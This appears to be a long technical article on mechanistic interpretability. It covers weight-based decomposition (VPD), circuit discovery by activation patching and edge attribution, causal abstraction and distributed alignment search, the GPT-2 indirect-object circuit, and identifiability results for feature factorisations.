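| Adversarial reconstruction | KL divergence under the most damaging masks found |
| Stochastic reconstruction | KL divergence under random masks |
| Importance | High values of g, so that few subcomponents count as needed |
| Frequency | Subcomponents that the model needs on many tokens |
| Remainder | The squared size of Δ |

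The frequency term is needed because two unrelated mechanisms can sometimes share one rank-one matrix. Suppose the model needs each mechanism at four tokens in a batch, and never needs both at the same token. One merged subcomponent has an importance of 1 at eight tokens, and two separate subcomponents each have an importance of 1 at four tokens, so the total importance is 8 either way. The frequency term multiplies each subcomponent's token count n by log₂(1 + n). This gives 8 × log₂ 9 ≈ 25.4 for the merged subcomponent and 2 × 4 × log₂ 5 ≈ 18.6 for the two separate ones, so training favours keeping them separate.

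The researchers ran VPD for 400,000 steps on batches of 64 passages from The Pile. They intervened on the model at every step but never controlled a property of the input. To find out what a subcomponent responds to, they looked at tokens where its importance was high and had a language model write a short label from up to 30 examples. These labels can be incomplete. For example, two subcomponents respond mostly to tokens right after the start of a passage, but their labels don't mention this pattern.

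### Why every combination has to work

A decomposition can reproduce a model's output using very few components on each input and still explain nothing. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine one with a separate component θₓ for every input x in the training data. They choose each θₓ so that a network with only those weights gives the original output on x, and they count it as needed only on x. They then add a component equal to the original weights minus all the others, and count it as never needed. The components now sum to the model's weights, each input needs only one of them, and the reconstruction is perfect. But constructing them doesn't require looking inside the model. They amount to a lookup table of inputs and outputs, which doesn't show how the model computes its answers or what it will do with a new input.

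A model with a single weight shows how VPD rules this out. Suppose the model doubles its input, so its weight is 2, and there are three training inputs. The lookup table has three components with weight 2 and a fourth with weight 2 − 6 = −4. On any training input, the output is correct if only the needed component is on (weight 2) or if all four are on (2 + 2 + 2 − 4 = 2). But VPD also tries masks that keep the needed component and one unneeded component on, with the other two off. If that unneeded component has weight 2, the total is 4, and the output is twice what it should be. A single component with weight 2 avoids this problem because it is needed on every input.

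The rule also applies to components that cancel each other out. If two components push the output in opposite directions, ablating both may leave it unchanged, while ablating just one changes it. VPD should then treat both as necessary.

The same requirement is what should allow explanations of single inputs to add up to an account of the model. Let S₁ be the components needed on input x₁, and S₂ those needed on x₂. Any component that is in S₂ but not in S₁ is unneeded on x₁, so leaving it on should not change the output there. A network built from both sets should therefore work on both inputs:

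f(x₁ | S₁) ≈ f(x₁ | S₁ ∪ S₂) and f(x₂ | S₂) ≈ f(x₂ | S₁ ∪ S₂)

where f(x | S) is the output on x when only the components in S are on. Researchers could keep merging explanations in this way, from single sentences to a behaviour such as closing brackets, and eventually to the whole model. With the lookup table, merging fails at the first step, because two of its components already give a weight of 4.

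Some evidence suggests that the requirement prevents needless splitting. SAEs and transcoders with larger dictionaries tend to replace a broad latent with several narrow ones. The researchers trained VPD with between half and four times the usual number of subcomponents, and the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In transcoders, nearly all the available latents were in use. When the researchers compared small and large versions of each decomposition, 57.0% of the latents in a small transcoder had more than one close match in a version eight times larger, compared with 2.7% of VPD's subcomponents. The 2.7% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because VPD's subcomponents had few close matches of any kind across versions.

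### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained the four-layer model on part of The Pile. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices but left out the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors and holds more than half of the model's 67 million parameters. Of the 38,912 initial subcomponents, about 10,000 remained "alive", meaning their average importance was above one millionth. An average of 205 subcomponents, about 2% of those alive, had an importance above zero at any one token.

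They then measured how well the decomposed model predicts text:

| Weights in use | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without Δ | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Subcomponents ablated by random amounts, as far as g allows | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

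The last column shows how far through training the original model was when it reached the same loss. Loss falls slowly late in training, so a small difference in loss can correspond to a lot of compute. Using only the roughly 205 subcomponents counted as needed at each token, the model predicts text about as well as it did 12% of the way through training. The only comparable figure the researchers found was 10%, for an SAE with 16 million latents in a single layer of GPT-4. They warn that this comparison assumes the two models were trained with similar efficiency.

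Masks optimised to do damage are a harder test. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of optimisation, 3.84 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. Ablating some sets of supposedly unneeded subcomponents therefore destroys the model's predictions, which weakens the argument that explanations of single inputs will add up.

Complete robustness may not be the right goal, though. Suppose 100 unused mechanisms each add random noise of +1 or −1 to some quantity. The total is typically around 10 in size, which the model may tolerate. But an optimiser could ablate only the negative contributions, leaving a total of about 50. To limit this, the researchers made the optimiser use the same values of r for all 128 passages in a test batch, so that it could not tune them to the noise in one passage. The divergence of 40.2 arose despite that limit, which suggests systematic flaws in the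 decomposition. The researchers think much better robustness is achievable, but they don't know how much is necessary for explanations to add up.

### Comparison with transcoders

The researchers also trained transcoders on the same model, some with a separate dictionary for each layer and others with latents that write to several layers. When trained, as usual, to reproduce the activations at each layer, the transcoders raised the model's loss more than VPD did at the same sparsity, under all three ways of counting active parts. But VPD had the advantage of training on the model's final output. When the transcoders trained on the final output too, VPD was no longer ahead in every setting.

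The results then depended on how the researchers connected the transcoders. With all four MLP blocks replaced, each transcoder can receive either the original model's activations ("clean inputs") or activations that already contain errors from earlier transcoders. These are the increases in loss for transcoders with one dictionary per layer:

| Tested with | Transcoders trained on clean inputs | Transcoders trained with earlier errors | VPD |
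|---|---|---|---|
| Clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 1.6–2.2 | 0.32–0.42 |
| Earlier errors | 2.9–3.5 | 0.32 at best | 0.32–0.42 |

The transcoders did well only under the conditions they were trained under. Bushnaq and colleagues infer that those trained with earlier errors had learned to compensate for those errors instead of reproducing what each MLP block does. VPD was worse than the best transcoders on clean inputs, but its loss hardly changed between conditions.

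VPD's subcomponents were about as easy to interpret as the latents of ordinary transcoders. The researchers tested this by asking a language model to spot which of five examples did not belong with the others. VPD did this well only when the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1.

VPD also applies to attention, where transcoders do not fit easily. An attention score comes from multiplying a query by a key, so splitting the query and key weight matrices splits the score into contributions from pairs of subcomponents. In layer 1, one pair is important at over 96% of tokens and directs attention to recent text. Ablating its query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Another pair connects verbs such as "is" and "seems" to an earlier "it". This pair often detects phrases like "it is", but also links verbs to an unrelated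 "it" in an earlier sentence.

### Tracing a pronoun and a bracket

The researchers choose a behaviour to analyse only after decomposing the model. To study a single prediction, they keep the subcomponents fixed and calculate new importance values for one prompt and one output token. They then use gradients to estimate how strongly the remaining subcomponents influence one another.

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. When the researchers required robustness to damaging masks, 150 subcomponents remained. Two routes contributed most to the prediction. In one, attention in layer 3 carries the information that "princess" is female to the position of "lost". The other starts from the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely. Ablating the last subcomponent on the "princess" route in the original model changed the top prediction to "his".

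Without the robustness requirement, only six subcomponents remained, and they matched these two routes almost exactly. On their own, they gave "her" a probability of 0.895, well above the full model's. But damaging masks on the other subcomponents reduced this to below 0.0005. The six are enough to promote "her", but not to suppress the parts of the model that promote other words. Bushnaq and colleagues believe many published circuits have the same weakness, because researchers found them without such a test. The larger graph is also incomplete, since damaging masks lowered its probability for "her" to 0.443.

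The researchers repeated the analysis with "The prince lost", which forms a minimal pair with the earlier prompt. Of the 160 subcomponents that remained, 95 were also among the previous 150, at the same positions. They still included the verb route but not the one carrying femaleness. The researchers also ran the "princess" prompt with just the six subcomponents from a small "prince" graph, and the model predicted "his". This suggests that the model predicts a male pronoun by default.

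Bracket closing was more complicated. After "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547, and 158 subcomponents remained in the graph. Ablating either of two important MLP subcomponents in the original model lowered the probability to 0.158 or 0.243, and ablating both lowered it to 0.046. The model then favoured other closing symbols, so it still had information that something was open, but not about which kind of bracket. Ablating the graph's layer 2 attention outputs had a similar effect, lowering ">" to 0.02 and raising ")" from 0.079 to 0.279. Information that layer 1 attention moves from the opening bracket also helps layer 2 attention find that bracket again.

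### Editing the weights by hand

If a subcomponent reads one direction and writes another, researchers can change what it writes without changing when it acts. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this with a subcomponent that responds to the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced its write vector with one that strongly promotes the letter "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. Promoting "o" after every colon would not have worked, because colons have many other uses.

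The manual edit made "o" much more likely. The researchers compared it with LoRA, an ordinary training method that learns a small addition to a weight matrix. With 947 examples, LoRA caused less unwanted change than the manual edit, both near emoticons and in other text. With ten examples, LoRA caused less unwanted change near emoticons but more elsewhere. The researchers had used the subcomponent to find the training examples for LoRA, so the decomposition helped both methods. They say they deliberately chose a behaviour for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated subcomponents.

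### What remains unexplained

The graphs show which subcomponents influence which others, but not the functions that connect them, so one cannot calculate the model's output from a graph alone. These functions are hardest to work out at the nonlinearities, because a subcomponent that reads from MLP neurons depends on all of them, and each neuron may combine many earlier subcomponents nonlinearly. A rough measurement in the MLP block of layer 0, which the researchers call preliminary evidence, suggested that many of the strong interactions occur within groups of related subcomponents or involve a few subcomponents that interact with almost everything. Gradient estimates can also be misleading, for example by understating the influence of information that passes through an attention head that attends almost entirely to one token.

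Scale is another limit, since even this model is far smaller than current language models. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that applying VPD only to a chosen subset of the data could save compute. This would recover the subcomponents relevant to that subset but miss others, so it would no longer be an attempt to account for the whole model.

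## The case for starting from a task and changing one thing at a time

Researchers who start from a task choose their prompts before analysing the model, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the model first and only then chose their prompts about a princess and a bracket.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, set out a theoretical basis for this approach. They point out that anyone who has the model can read every weight and activation and calculate how each number follows from the others. This is a complete causal explanation of every output, but it gives a person almost no understanding. A more useful account would use a few variables that people can name, such as "which name the sentence repeats". Causal abstraction is a mathematical theory of when such an account correctly simplifies the network, rather than just sounding plausible.

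### Why a causal claim needs a contrast

When we say that one thing caused another, we are making a claim about what would have happened otherwise. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson card. It would be misleading to say that the bird pecked because the card was crimson, since it would have pecked at a scarlet card too. To learn this, someone has to show the bird a scarlet card and then one that isn't red, because watching it peck at crimson cards isn't enough.

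The same applies to language models. On the prompt in which John gives away an apple, a dictionary may list dozens of active latents, but the list doesn't show which of them make the model prefer "Mary" to "John", or a name to some other word. Answering each of these two questions requires a separate comparison.

A task also provides a measure of success. Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, define a task by a dataset and a measure of performance on it. With both, a researcher can test whether a head matters by removing its contribution and checking whether the score on those prompts falls. Reconstruction error can stay low even when a dictionary lacks the rare feature that decides the answer.

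Most importantly, an experiment can show that a claim about a named variable is false. Suppose a researcher claims that a certain part of layer 7 stores which name the sentence repeats. Copying that part's values from a run on a sentence that repeats "Mary" into a run on one that repeats "John" should then change the model's answer. If it doesn't, the claim is false. Geiger and colleagues note that people who study the weather, brains or economies cannot test their theories so strictly, because they cannot measure and change every quantity exactly. They apply the same standard to factorisations, treating the usefulness of any division of a network into parts as a hypothesis that experiments can refute.

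### From a minimal pair to a circuit

In the running example, the original prompt is *When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to*, and the changed prompt has "Mary" in place of the second "John". The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The subtraction cancels anything that raises both logits equally, such as information that the next word is a name. Wang and colleagues found an average difference of 3.56 in favour of the correct name in GPT-2 small. A difference of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the other.

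The numbers in the rest of this example are invented. Suppose the logit difference is 4 on the original prompt and −4 on the changed one, where "John" is correct. The researcher runs the model on the changed prompt and saves its activations, then runs the original prompt 144 times, once for each attention head, replacing that head's output with its saved value. If replacing one head lowers the difference from 4 to 1, that head accounts for 3 of the 8 units that separate the two prompts, or 37.5%. If replacing another lowers it only to 3.9, that head accounts for about 1%. The shares need not add up to 100%, because heads affect one another.

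The researcher repeats this for many pairs of prompts and averages the results. Hsu and colleagues typically find that 10 to 100 examples are enough for stable results. The heads with the largest average effects, perhaps the top 5%, form a candidate circuit.

This ranking doesn't show how the heads are connected. A head can raise the logit of "Mary" directly or by changing where a later head attends. To separate these routes, Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which replaces a head's output only along chosen paths, such as the one from that head straight to the logits. Other heads still receive the original output. Researchers can also use path patching to measure how much one head affects another.

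### Faithfulness and the choice of ablation

To test whether the candidate circuit is enough on its own, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure its faithfulness, the share of the model's behaviour that remains:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is the average logit difference. G is the whole model, C is the model with only the circuit intact, and ∅ is the model with every component ablated.

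In the invented example, m(G) is 4. Suppose the researcher ablates each component by giving it its value on the changed prompt. Ablating all of them reproduces the model's answer to that prompt, so m(∅) is −4. If the circuit alone has a logit difference of 2.8, its faithfulness is

(2.8 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 6.8 / 8 = 0.85

A different ablation might remove all information that distinguishes the names, making m(∅) equal to 0. A circuit that reached 2.8 would then have a faithfulness of 2.8/4 = 0.7. Researchers often require at least 0.8, so a logit difference of 2.8 would be enough with the first kind of ablation but not with this one. Faithfulness can also exceed 1. If the circuit leaves out heads that work against the correct answer, its logit difference might be 4.4, which gives 8.4/8 = 1.05 with the first kind of ablation.

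The choice of ablation also determines what information the rest of the model keeps:

| Replacement value | What the ablation removes | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | The component's whole contribution | Later layers may depend on a constant part of it |
| Average over a set of prompts | Whatever varies among those prompts | Information common to all of them remains |
| Value on the changed prompt | Whatever differs between the two prompts | Information common to both remains |

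For example, a head might always add about 10 to some quantity, with 1 more for "Mary" and 1 less for "John". Replacing its output with its average removes only the information about which name is present, while replacing it with zero also removes the 10, which could disrupt later layers for reasons unrelated to names.

Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, so they instead replaced activations with averages over sentences with three unrelated names, such as one in which a third person gives the apple. Their ordinary prompts always repeat a name, and averages over those prompts would have kept that information in the parts of the model outside the circuit. They also averaged separately within each sentence pattern to keep the grammar the same. Their circuit therefore explains how the model chooses between two names, but not how it predicts that a name should come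 next.

### Estimating all the effects at once

Patching 144 heads one at a time is feasible, but patching every connection between components, or every MLP neuron at every token position, is much slower. One automated method, ACDC, tests connections by patching and discards those that matter little. Hsu and colleagues report that ACDC often takes hours to find a circuit.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects from gradients instead. An edge is a connection between two components. For an edge from component u to component v, the estimate is

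(a′ᵤ − aᵤ) · ∂m/∂xᵥ

where aᵤ and a′ᵤ are the outputs of u on the original and changed prompts, and xᵥ is the input to v. The first factor is how far the signal would move, and the second is how steeply the measure m changes as the signal starts to move. The method needs only two forward runs of the model and one backward run to score every edge.

This assumes that m changes at a constant rate as the activation moves from its original value to its changed one. Suppose m equals an activation a but never exceeds 1, and a is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the changed one. Patching would lower m from 1 to 0. But the gradient at a = 3 is 0, because small changes there don't affect m, so EAP gives this important activation a score of 0. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes this as a known failure of the method.

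*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced a correction, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. Each point is a mixture of the prompts' input embeddings, the vectors that represent their tokens. In the small example, suppose a equals 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3 at five such points. The gradient is 1 at the first point and 0 at the others, so it averages 0.2. Multiplying this by the change of −3 gives an estimate of −0.6, which is much closer to the true effect of −1. Using more points would bring the estimate closer.

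On many tasks, EAP-IG produced more faithful circuits than EAP, though circuits based on actual patching were sometimes better than both. Errors in the estimates matter less if researchers then test the circuit by real ablation. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) does this by scoring all edges with EAP-IG and then searching for the smallest set of high-scoring edges that retains at least 80% of the model's performance.

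EAP and EAP-IG both need a changed prompt that aligns with the original, which limits the behaviours researchers can study with them. Hsu and colleagues avoid gradients by splitting each activation into a part of interest and a remainder, and calculating how both parts pass through the model. Their method takes seconds. On three standard tasks, its rankings agreed closely with circuits researchers had found by hand, though this is good evidence only if those circuits are correct. Hsu and colleagues still have to choose the part of interest, usually the difference from an average activation, and they say the right choice can depend on the task.

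### Testing a named variable

A faithful circuit shows which components are enough for a behaviour, but not what their activations represent. Geiger and colleagues similarly argue that ablation can show that a model uses a concept but not how it uses it.

An interchange intervention tests a more specific claim. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm with named variables and proposes where the network stores each one. The researcher then runs the network on a base input, but sets the proposed location to the value it has on a second input, the source. This operation is activation patching, and Geiger and colleagues propose treating the two terms as synonyms. The claim is more specific because the researcher can predict the result of every swap by making the same swap in the algorithm.

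In the indirect object task, for example, the model might keep track of the repeated name by storing either the name itself ("John") or the position where it first appeared ("second"). The original prompt has "Mary and John", and a suitable source prompt has "John and Mary", with John giving the apple in both. If the patched activation stores the name, that name is "John" in both prompts, so the answer remains "Mary". If it stores the position, the patch changes "second" to "first", so the model avoids "Mary" and answers "John". This experiment can therefore distinguish between two explanations that predict the same answers on ordinary prompts.

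Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same output. A score of 100% means they agreed on every swap tested, but it doesn't rule out a different algorithm that fits equally well.

These swaps also differ from steering. Steering can change a model's output by pushing its activations along a direction in which they never vary on real inputs. A swap along that direction would do nothing, because the base and source inputs always have the same value there. Geiger and colleagues therefore think steering can show how to control a network without showing how it reasons.

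The proposed location need not be a set of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, demonstrate this with a tiny network that outputs "true" only when both of its inputs, x₁ and x₂, are 1. It has two hidden neurons:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8, which gives the right answer on all four possible inputs. To test the hypothesis that h₁ stores the first input and h₂ the second, we can use (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, and copy h₁ from the source. The algorithm then has 1 for both inputs and outputs "true". But the network has h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 0.94, which add up to 1.54, so it outputs "false".

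The network stores the two inputs separately, but not in single neurons. Rotating the hidden values by 20 degrees gives two new coordinates that equal x₁ and x₂ exactly, and swaps along these coordinates always work. The failure was easy to miss because swapping h₁ gives the wrong output on only this one of the 16 possible combinations of base and source, so the mistaken claim is 94% accurate.

In a real network, researchers don't know the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it from examples. It rotates the activations with an orthogonal matrix Q, copies some of the rotated coordinates from the source into the base, and rotates the result back:

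h_new = Qᵀ[(I − D)Q h_base + D Q h_source]

The matrix D has ones on its diagonal for the coordinates to copy and zeros elsewhere. The network then continues from h_new, and gradient descent adjusts Q until the output matches the algorithm's answer as often as possible. The final check, described in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025), measures accuracy on swaps held out from training. The original method requires researchers to try different numbers of coordinates. A later version, which *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied to the language model Alpaca, learns this number along with Q.

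Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a small network that receives four objects, w, x, y and z, and has to decide whether "w = x" and "y = z" are both true or both false. DAS found separate subspaces for "w = x" and "y = z", with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. They could not break these subspaces down further into representations of the individual objects, which is good evidence that the network calculates the two comparisons.

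They also trained a language model to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ in a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". DAS again reached 100% for a variable that records whether the first word implies the second. But this time the subspace could be split into representations of the two words. Copying both words from the source also copies the relation between them, so the swaps succeeded even though the model had not yet calculated the relation at that point. Researchers can therefore mislabel a variable despite a perfect score unless they also test simpler alternatives.

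### The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small

In 2022, Wang and colleagues used these methods to trace the indirect object task through GPT-2 small. They started at the output and worked backwards, using path patching to find the heads that affected each later stage. They created the changed input by replacing the names in each prompt with three unrelated ones.

Three heads in layers 9 and 10 directly raised the correct name's logit the most. On average, they gave the indirect object 59% of their attention. The researchers suspected that these heads copy whatever name they attend to, and tested this by calculating what each head would output if it attended to a single name. That name was among the five tokens the head promoted most in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers called these heads name movers. Two other heads lowered the logit of the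 name they attended to.

The next step was to explain why name movers attend to "Mary" instead of "John". Four heads in layers 7 and 8 attend mostly to the second "John" and make the name movers attend less to the first one. These four heads depend on earlier heads that detect the repetition. The whole circuit finds the names in the sentence, rules out the repeated one and outputs the one that remains.

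The researchers also tested whether the earlier heads pass on the repeated name or its position. When they patched in these heads' outputs from sentences in which the position had changed, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the four later heads themselves. Changing the names but keeping their positions had less than 8% of that effect. The earlier heads therefore mostly pass on the position. Inspecting ordinary prompts could not have separated the two, because the name and its position imply the same answer there.

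The full circuit has 26 heads, counting only the token positions where each one matters. With everything else ablated, it kept 87% of the model's logit difference. (This figure is a simple ratio, without the correction for m(∅).) But other tests showed that the circuit was incomplete:

- When the researchers ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit.
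- They then removed the same heads from both the circuit and the whole model, and compared the results. The two stayed similar for randomly chosen heads, but an automated search found sets for which they differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.
- A simpler circuit without the backup heads or the two heads that oppose the correct name came within 0.1 of the whole model's logit difference. High faithfulness therefore doesn't show that a circuit includes every part that the model can use.

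The circuit helped the researchers predict a mistake. If the model works by ruling out the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. To test this, the researchers added a short sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", between the sentence introducing the two people and the one where John gives something away. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one on 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence was about John instead, this happened on only 0.4%, so the added length was not the cause. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit.

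### The same task in text and images

Models that accept both text and images are often less accurate when the information comes as an image. For example, they may correctly count the bananas in a list of words but miscount them in a picture. To find out why, a more recent study, *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025), kept the task the same, changed only the form of the information, and compared the two circuits. The five tasks were counting objects, simple arithmetic, naming the colour of an object from its position, recalling facts about people and landmarks, and judging the mood of a scene. The study tested three models with roughly 7 to 12 billion parameters.

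They searched for a separate circuit for each model, task and form. They used integrated gradients, with five points between prompts, to estimate the importance of every attention head and MLP neuron, and kept the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 80%. On average, the text circuits contained 7% of the components and the image circuits 15%. Image circuits are expected to be larger because images take up more token positions.

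Only 18% of the components were common to both circuits on average. This could mean that the models solve each task in two different ways, or that different components do the same job. To find out, the researchers divided each circuit into three parts and swapped one part at a time between the text and image circuits:

| Part of the prompt | Overlap between circuits, corrected for chance | Effect of swapping this part |
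|---|---|---|
| The text or image itself | Close to zero | Faithfulness fell to the level of random components |
| The question | 12% | Little loss |
| The last position, where the answer comes out | 38% | Little loss |

The circuits therefore process the question and produce the answer in interchangeable ways, though mostly with different components. They process the text or image itself differently.

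This finding led to a possible fix. The researchers compared the activations for each image with those for the matching text and found that the two became more similar in later layers, after the model had already passed information from the image to later positions. They reasoned that the model might do better if it had the more text-like activations sooner. So they ran the model once, saved the image activations from layers in its second half, and inserted them into layers in its first half during a second run. This needs no further training.

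Accuracy on image prompts rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, which closed about 32% of the gap with text. Gains ranged from 0.3 points for factual recall in Qwen2-7B-VL to 17.8 points for judging mood in Pixtral-12B. Nikankin and colleagues tried many combinations of layers and reported the best, which tends to overstate improvements. The second run also gives the model more computation, which might help by itself. To check this, they applied a similar procedure to text prompts and found smaller gains than for image prompts in about 79% of cases. This supports their explanation, but in the remaining cases extra computation could account for much of the improvement.

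The matched prompts kept the question and the facts the same, so the researchers could attribute the difference between circuits to the form of the information. The prompts used to find each individual circuit were less tightly controlled. The researchers paired each prompt with a random one from the same task that had a different answer, so the two could differ in several ways at once.

### What a single task leaves out

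This kind of experiment misses anything that stays the same in both prompts, including properties the researcher never thought to vary. It also covers only the components the researcher chooses to examine. Wang and colleagues, for example, left the MLP blocks intact throughout. In preliminary tests, the model could still do the task when they ablated any single MLP block except the first. It failed when they ablated all the blocks after the first together, so the MLPs contribute something that the circuit doesn't describe.

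The prompts have to be simple. Nikankin and colleagues used only questions with one-word answers and discarded prompts that didn't fit a fixed template. They avoided harder visual problems because current open models do badly on them, and it makes less sense to look for the mechanism behind an ability that a model lacks. Whether the components in a circuit do the same job elsewhere is a separate question.

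Even a small change to the prompts can produce behaviour that a circuit doesn't explain. In the sentences that repeated both names, the four heads that normally attend to the second "John" also attended to the second "Mary". This never happens on the original prompts, which mention Mary only once. Wang and colleagues had predicted from the circuit that such sentences would lead GPT-2 small to make mistakes, but they could not fully explain how the model processes them.

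## Whether a factorisation is unique when nothing is controlled

Researchers who factorise a model without a task choose its parts using only the data and a general requirement such as sparsity. If several quite different factorisations meet the requirement equally well, researchers have no reason to treat any one of them as the list of the model's features. Statisticians call a problem identifiable when the data and the assumptions allow only one answer, apart from trivial changes such as listing the same parts in another order.

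### Two sources and a rotation

Suppose a layer has only two dimensions, and every activation has the form

x = s₁d₁ + s₂d₂

Here d₁ and d₂ are directions of length 1 at right angles. The sources s₁ and s₂ are independent random numbers that follow the same bell curve (a Gaussian distribution), with mean 0 and variance 1. Now rotate both directions by 45 degrees:

e₁ = (d₁ + d₂)/√2 and e₂ = (d₂ − d₁)/√2

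The same activation equals t₁e₁ + t₂e₂, where t₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and t₂ = (s₂ − s₁)/√2. For example, if s₁ is 3 and s₂ is 1, then t₁ is about 2.83 and t₂ is about −1.41.

The rotated sources are also independent and follow the same bell curve. The probability of an activation depends only on s₁² + s₂², its squared distance from the origin, and rotation doesn't change this value (it is 10 in the example either way). Both accounts therefore predict the same data, as would an account rotated by any other angle. A researcher who only records activations cannot choose between them, however many they record.

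Suppose the researcher can instead obtain a pair of inputs in which s₁ rises by one unit and s₂ stays the same. Subtracting one activation from the other gives

x′ − x = (s₁ + 1)d₁ + s₂d₂ − s₁d₁ − s₂d₂ = d₁

The rotated account can also describe this pair, with t₁ rising by 0.71 and t₂ falling by 0.71. The researcher can rule it out because they know that only one source changed.

This reasoning assumes that the layer is linear. If x also contained a term s₁s₂v, for some direction v, the difference would be d₁ + s₂v, which depends on s₂. The reasoning also assumes that only s₁ changed. If s₂ had also risen by half a unit, the difference would be d₁ + 0.5d₂. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" has this problem, because it changes both the identity and the position of the indirect object. Researchers control the words of a prompt, but they have to assume that changing the words alters only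 one of the model's variables.

### Why more data does not help

Bell curves are a convenient example, but the problem is much wider. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove a general result from these premises:

- There are at least two underlying variables, they are independent, and they have a probability density.
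- Some process, which may be nonlinear, produces the data from these variables.
- The method sees only the data and assumes nothing further about the process.

For any such set of variables, there are infinitely many others that have the same distribution but whose variables each depend on all the original ones. A representation that separates the variables in one set therefore mixes those in another. All these sets can produce exactly the same data, so the data cannot show which one is right. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, add that this holds even with unlimited data.

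A factorisation can fail to be unique even when the factors don't follow a bell curve. Suppose s₁ and s₂ are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. If we stretch each so that it follows a bell curve, rotate the pair by 45 degrees, and squeeze each result back to an even spread between 0 and 1, the two new numbers are also independent and evenly spread, but each depends on both s₁ and s₂.

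Hyvärinen and Pajunen had published a similar result in 1999 for nonlinear ICA, which tries to recover independent sources after an unknown nonlinear function has mixed them. If the observations are independent draws from one distribution, knowing that the sources are independent is not enough, in general, to recover them.

These results concern arbitrary processes. Real data may have structure that helps a method find the right answer, if the method prefers answers with that structure. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets in which they knew the true variables, such as an object's shape and position. They compared six methods, each with 50 random seeds (the starting numbers for training). The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation between models, and a lucky run with poor settings could easily beat an unlucky one with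 the best settings. They found no way to recognise the good runs without labels.

### Assumptions that restore uniqueness

Linear ICA can find a unique factorisation if the sources do not follow bell curves. Suppose s₁ and s₂ are spread evenly between −1 and 1, so that the activations fill a square. The rotated source t₁ reaches its maximum only at the corner where s₁ and s₂ are both 1, and there t₂ must be 0. Since t₁ gives information about t₂, the rotated sources are not independent, so ICA can reject them and recover the original directions up to order, sign and length. The stretching trick from the nonlinear case cannot be used here because the mixing must be linear.

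Sparsity can do the same for dictionaries with more directions than dimensions. In the dictionary containing (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the activation (1, 1) had two descriptions, with coefficients (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The difference between these codes is (1, 1, −1), which the dictionary turns into zero. In general, two codes with at most k nonzero coefficients each can describe the same activation only if their difference, which has at most 2k, gives zero. The restricted isometry property, a condition from signal processing, excludes this by requiring

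(1 − δ)‖c‖² ≤ ‖cD‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖c‖²

for every code c with at most 2k nonzero coefficients and some δ below 1. Put loosely, any small group of directions must be close to orthogonal.

This determines the codes if the dictionary is known. For an unknown dictionary, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that every activation is an exact sum of at most K features, that the dictionary satisfies the lower half of the condition above, and that every combination of K features occurs with sufficiently varied strengths. They prove that any other exact dictionary of the same size and sparsity then contains the same features, and that a smaller exact dictionary must use at least 2K directions for at least one input.

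Their example is a vocabulary with a single word for "sidewalk and tree". The combined word saves space if the two usually appear together, but describing a tree alone then requires that word plus another meaning "no sidewalk". The theorem does not rule out larger dictionaries that use K directions at a time.

Another remedy is to record an auxiliary variable, which is observed alongside the data and changes how the sources are distributed. In the rotation example, suppose s₁ has variance 4 and s₂ has variance 1 in news articles, and the reverse in computer code. Within the news articles, the rotated sources have a covariance of (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5, so they are not independent there and the researcher can reject them.

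In *Concept Component Analysis*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) use a related condition for language models, that there are enough sufficiently different next tokens. Under this and other assumptions, a model's representation is approximately a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of concepts. Many ways to unmix it would still fit, so they require sparsity to choose among them. They warn that limited data and imperfect optimisation often break the conditions under which sparsity guarantees a single answer.

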